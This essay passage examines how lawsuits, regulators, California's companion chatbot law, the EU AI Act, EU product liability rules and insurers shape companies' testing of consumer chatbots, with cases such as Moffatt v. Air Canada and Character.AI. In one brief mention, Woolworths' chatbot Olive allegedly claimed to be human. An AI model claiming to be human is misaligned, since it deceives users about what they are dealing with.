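Enforcement can also discourage companies from making specific promises. A company lawyer may worry that someone will forget to test one feature, and so replace "we will test every feature for bias" with "we seek to respect people's interests". Walmart's new wording fits this explanation, though the company may have had other reasons for the change. Critics who attack only broken promises could unintentionally reward companies that make vague promises.

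Pinterest's chief executive wrote in *The Napster phase of AI needs to end* (Ready, 2026) that the company wants social media and AI companies to compete on their safety records, above a minimum set by regulation. Customers would need records to compare, but Pinterest's own responsible AI page contains no test results. The company could start by publishing how many generative features it reviewed, delayed, and cancelled last year. Competitors would learn little from these numbers, and readers could see whether the review process ever changes a launch.

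## Whether law makes companies review more

Few laws require a company to test a chatbot before releasing it. Data protection law requires a written assessment, as it did for Snap, but most other laws require a company to pay for harm, tell users they are talking to software, or answer an official's questions afterwards. Such laws can still lead to more review if companies expect skipping it to cost more than doing it.

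### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people who travel because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel.

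Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 in total and applied for the lower fare on 17 November. In February 2023, after months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund. Moffatt took the dispute to a tribunal that decides small claims in British Columbia.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The airline did not explain the first argument. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate entity made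 the case famous, but it was Rivers's summary of the airline's argument.

Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot was part of the website, and customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (By the decision's own figures, two slips in the arithmetic left the damages C$20 too low.)

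A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) called the ruling's analysis rather superficial but expected many similar cases. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) called the decision a milestone, though only a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision matters because it rejected the easiest excuse a company could offer. The same reasoning would apply to a rented model, since its replies also appear on the company's own site.

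Moffatt v. Air Canada may not have involved generative AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the chatbot's answer was prewritten, an employee could have found the mistake by comparing the script with the policy page.

The tribunal's ruling against Air Canada requires reasonable care, but it did not have to decide how much testing that involves, because the airline offered no evidence that it had done any. A company with good test records might have a defence. The sum awarded is also too small to matter much to an airline. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers in the same way, each loses C$650, and ten go to a tribunal. The airline pays those ten about C$8,000, including interest and fees, and keeps about C$640,000 that it owes the others.

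### Federal questions and state lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment" of chatbots that act as companions. It also asked how they approve characters, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. Most of the seven are known for building their own models, and Snap is the clearest exception.

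The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Commissioner Holyoak had urged it to do so after reports that companies might have ignored their own employees' warnings about protecting young users. The companies' answers could show whether reviewers had the authority to delay a launch, but more than a year later the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. The orders may have prompted the seven companies to improve their records or tests, though outsiders can't tell. No airline, retailer or toymaker received an order.

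A separate FTC investigation could lead to penalties. The agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was examining whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had broken consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are model suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted that neither CBS nor ABC described the specific conduct the FTC was examining.

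State attorneys general can sue without waiting for a federal agency or a new AI law. They can use general laws against deceptive and unfair business practices, typically by alleging that a company called a product safe when it knew otherwise. A lawsuit can also reveal internal messages that no company would publish, as Utah's case against Snap did. That disclosure is probably what helps safety reviewers most, because an executive who expects a court to read a warning has more reason to respond to it.

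These suits are slow. Because they concern what a company told the public as much as what it tested, they can also lead companies to make vaguer promises.

### California's companion chatbot law

California has written more specific duties into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state, so a company can't avoid the law by using another company's model. Its definition of a companion chatbot, which California later used in its toy ban, excludes bots used only for customer service, such as a supermarket's refund assistant. It probably includes My AI, which Snap once called an "AI best friend".

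Most of the duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. An operator must:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial, if a reasonable person might think it was human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service;
- remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to AI;
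- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexual images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

To meet these duties, a company has to plan for suicidal users, which some companies would not otherwise do. But the law doesn't require it to test whether the plan works. A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by independent third parties. The enacted text does not require them. Operators must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", but the Daily Journal points out that the law doesn't specify which methods qualify.

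From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that a chatbot had become better at detecting distress, that more distressed people were using it, or that its filter was reacting to harmless messages. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of conversations, including some without a referral.

Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If a software fault stopped the reminder due every three hours for 10,000 teenagers, and each could show some injury, damages would total at least $10 million. That liability gives companies a good reason to test the reminder, which is ordinary software, but a weaker reason to test the chatbot's replies about self-harm, because an operator can argue that it complied by maintaining a protocol, even if the protocol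 failed.

The law firm ZwillGen also points out that the special protections for minors apply only when the operator "knows" a user is under 18. On a literal reading, a company that never asks about age has fewer duties than one that checks. Snap collects birthdates, so it would have difficulty claiming that it didn't know a user was a minor.

### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties among three roles. A company that builds a chatbot on a rented model and offers it under its own name is normally a "provider" of an AI system, although "deployer" may sound like the right term. The European Commission's nonbinding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the roles.

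| Role in the Act | Example | Relevant duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | OpenAI, when it rents out a GPT model | Give documentation to companies that build on the model, and reduce systemic risks if the model poses them |
| Provider of an AI system | A retailer with its own-brand shopping assistant built on that model | Make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and mark generated content so that software can detect it |
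| Deployer | A newspaper that uses a finished AI tool to write articles | Label deepfakes and some AI-written text about matters of public interest |

One company can hold more than one role. A retailer that buys a finished chatbot and uses it unmodified may be only a deployer, while the vendor is the provider. If the retailer retrains the chatbot and relaunches it under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system. A retailer that only adds its own name and system prompt should still assume it is a provider, because the definition of a provider includes companies that have a system developed for them and offer it under their own brand.

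Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are dealing with AI, whatever the system's level of risk, unless this is obvious. Companies with systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to start marking the output as AI-generated. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities will do most of the enforcement.

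The Act's strictest duties, which include risk management and testing, apply to high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment postponed these duties. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2028 to other high-risk systems. An ordinary consumer chatbot, such as a shopping or travel assistant, would probably not count as high-risk, so the delay is unlikely to affect it. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

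For most consumer chatbots, the Act currently requires a notice and a machine-readable mark but doesn't require anyone to check whether the answers are right. A tester should still make sure the chatbot doesn't contradict the notice by claiming to be human, as Woolworths' Olive allegedly did. The documentation that suppliers must give to companies building on their models may be more useful, since a lack of information often hinders review.

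The Act also contains one incentive for a more thorough review. A publisher doesn't have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The Commission doesn't count a spelling check as a review. The reviewer must examine the substance and have relevant knowledge, or an editor must have the authority to change or reject the text. A publisher that wants to avoid the label therefore needs people with skills and authority, but adding the label is much cheaper.

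### Product liability from December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will make it easier for injured Europeans to sue over faulty software. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, even when the software runs on a remote server. If a defect causes harm, a manufacturer that was not careless is still liable.

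Suppose a talking bear tells a child where to find matches, and the child is burned. The toymaker is liable if the bear is defective, including through a defect in a component it chose to build in. The company that supplied the language model is also liable if the model was a defective component that made the bear defective. The family could claim the full amount from either company. A contract between the two companies can't reduce the family's rights, so the supplier's standard terms would matter only in a dispute between the companies over who should finally pay.

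A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. This defence fits rented models closely, since the supplier would presumably blame the system prompt. The toymaker would want to show that the model failed despite a sensible prompt, and would need saved versions of the prompt, dated test results and a record of which model was running to do so.

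Several other rules favour the injured person. A warning can't make a defective product safe, so labelling a chatbot "experimental" would help a company less in court than it does with the public. The directive's introduction includes the foreseeable behaviour of children among the uses a manufacturer must expect. A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that the fault arrived after launch in a software update within its control, including an update it authorised another company to supply. A company would therefore find it hard to blame the vendor alone for a change like the one that brought generated answers to the eating disorders chatbot Tessa.

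The directive doesn't directly require testing. A company is equally liable for an injury caused by a defect however long it tested, so testing mainly helps when it finds the defect. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can exclude it. That defence would be weak if a consumer group had found the defect within an hour of conversation with the product.

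Claimants with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Law firm Reed Smith's guide, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), advises companies to work out now where they keep their testing records and how quickly they could explain them. The disclosure rule could discourage testing in one respect, because a company that never tested has no embarrassing results to disclose. The directive partly deals with this by letting courts presume a defect when one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

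The rules cover injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data files. They don't cover purely financial loss, so they would not have helped Jake Moffatt. It is also unclear how they apply to bad advice. The directive treats software as a product but not information, and a company could argue that a chatbot's reply is information. A claimant would answer that the software generated the reply, and that software able to generate such a reply is unsafe. The claimant's argument seems stronger to me when a toy speaks to a child, but courts haven't decided the question.

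National governments also have to write the directive into their own law. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August 2026, and twelve more countries had drafts. No court has yet applied the new rules, so any claim about their effect on review is a prediction.

### What insurers exclude and what they ask

Insurers could make companies review more by charging less to cover a well-tested chatbot, as they do for a building with sprinklers. So far, many seem to prefer avoiding the risk. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three standard exclusions for generative AI from ISO, a business owned by the data company Verisk and unrelated to the standards body behind ISO 42001. One removes cover for injury and property damage under a product liability policy. A toymaker with this exclusion might have no cover for the burned child.

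The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and professional liability insurance, which rules out claims over a company's use of AI and over its AI policies and procedures. Nobody yet knows how many insurers will adopt such terms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, expects rapid adoption but says broad exclusions could make insurance harder to sell. Older insurance policies may cover AI by default because they don't mention it.

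If an insurance policy excludes AI failures, the company has to pay for them itself, which matters more to an established brand than to a startup with few assets. The insurer also has less reason to ask for the company's test results.

Some insurers examine a customer's AI systems and governance before agreeing to provide cover, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. However, an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive criterion. Insurers also lack the data they need to set prices. Mosaic Insurance called the output of large language models "a black box" and declined to cover it, according to Tom's Hardware. Proeve's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that companies won't share data they fear somebody could use against them.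 Independent testers could give insurers a rating without handing over every failed conversation.

### What companies changed under pressure

Snap is the best-documented case of a company that improved its assessment after a regulator intervened. Character.AI made a larger change to its product. According to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026), in 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in 2026 it announced more help for users who mention self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations. Character.AI described the 2025 steps as "more conservative than our peers".

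Families had been suing Character.AI over teenagers' deaths and self-harm, and parents and lawmakers were criticising it, so the law was probably one cause among several. The company also dealt with the risk mainly by removing the users most likely to be harmed. This doesn't show that it gained more testers or gave them more authority, though a good review could well have recommended the removal.

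Character Technologies, which owns Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia then opposed its plan to auction users' data, including the chats of 2.1 million minors, according to Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026). Legal pressure can change a company's behaviour while it has something to lose, but a bankrupt company may be unable to pay the people it harmed, and its creditors may want to sell data it promised to protect.

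In February 2023, a year before the ruling, Air Canada's representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. If Air Canada did fix the chatbot, the complaint, rather than the ruling, seems to have prompted the repair, which makes the case weaker evidence that law leads companies to review more.

Legal duties can also produce paperwork with little thought behind it, such as Snap's one-word risk ratings. California's law could lead to similar paperwork because it requires a protocol but no audit. The public evidence doesn't show that law increases review capacity, because none of it includes a count of reviewers, hours of testing or delayed launches before and after a law took effect.

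### Who can afford to comply

Critics of regulation argue that its costs fall hardest on small companies. Suppose a retailer tests its chatbot with 3,000 conversations, which takes 150 hours at $50 an hour. The testing costs $7,500 regardless of how many people use the chatbot, which is 75 cents per user for a retailer with 10,000 users and less than a tenth of a cent for one with ten million. If lawyers then charge $10,000 per state to check the chatbot against the laws of ten states, the smaller retailer pays another $10 per user and the larger one pays another cent.

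In this example, differences between laws cost the small retailer far more than testing does. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar argument. Ambrose warns that the nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators could lead to differing laws that complicate compliance without doing much to protect children. She prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A single national testing standard would address her concern about differing state laws, though companies would still disagree about how strict it should be.

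Small companies get some relief. EU authorities can consider a company's size when they set fines, and the 2026 amendment eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers can reasonably ask a small company for shorter documents and fewer reports. Fewer tests are harder to justify for a feature that could seriously injure someone, because the risk in each conversation doesn't depend on how many customers the company has.
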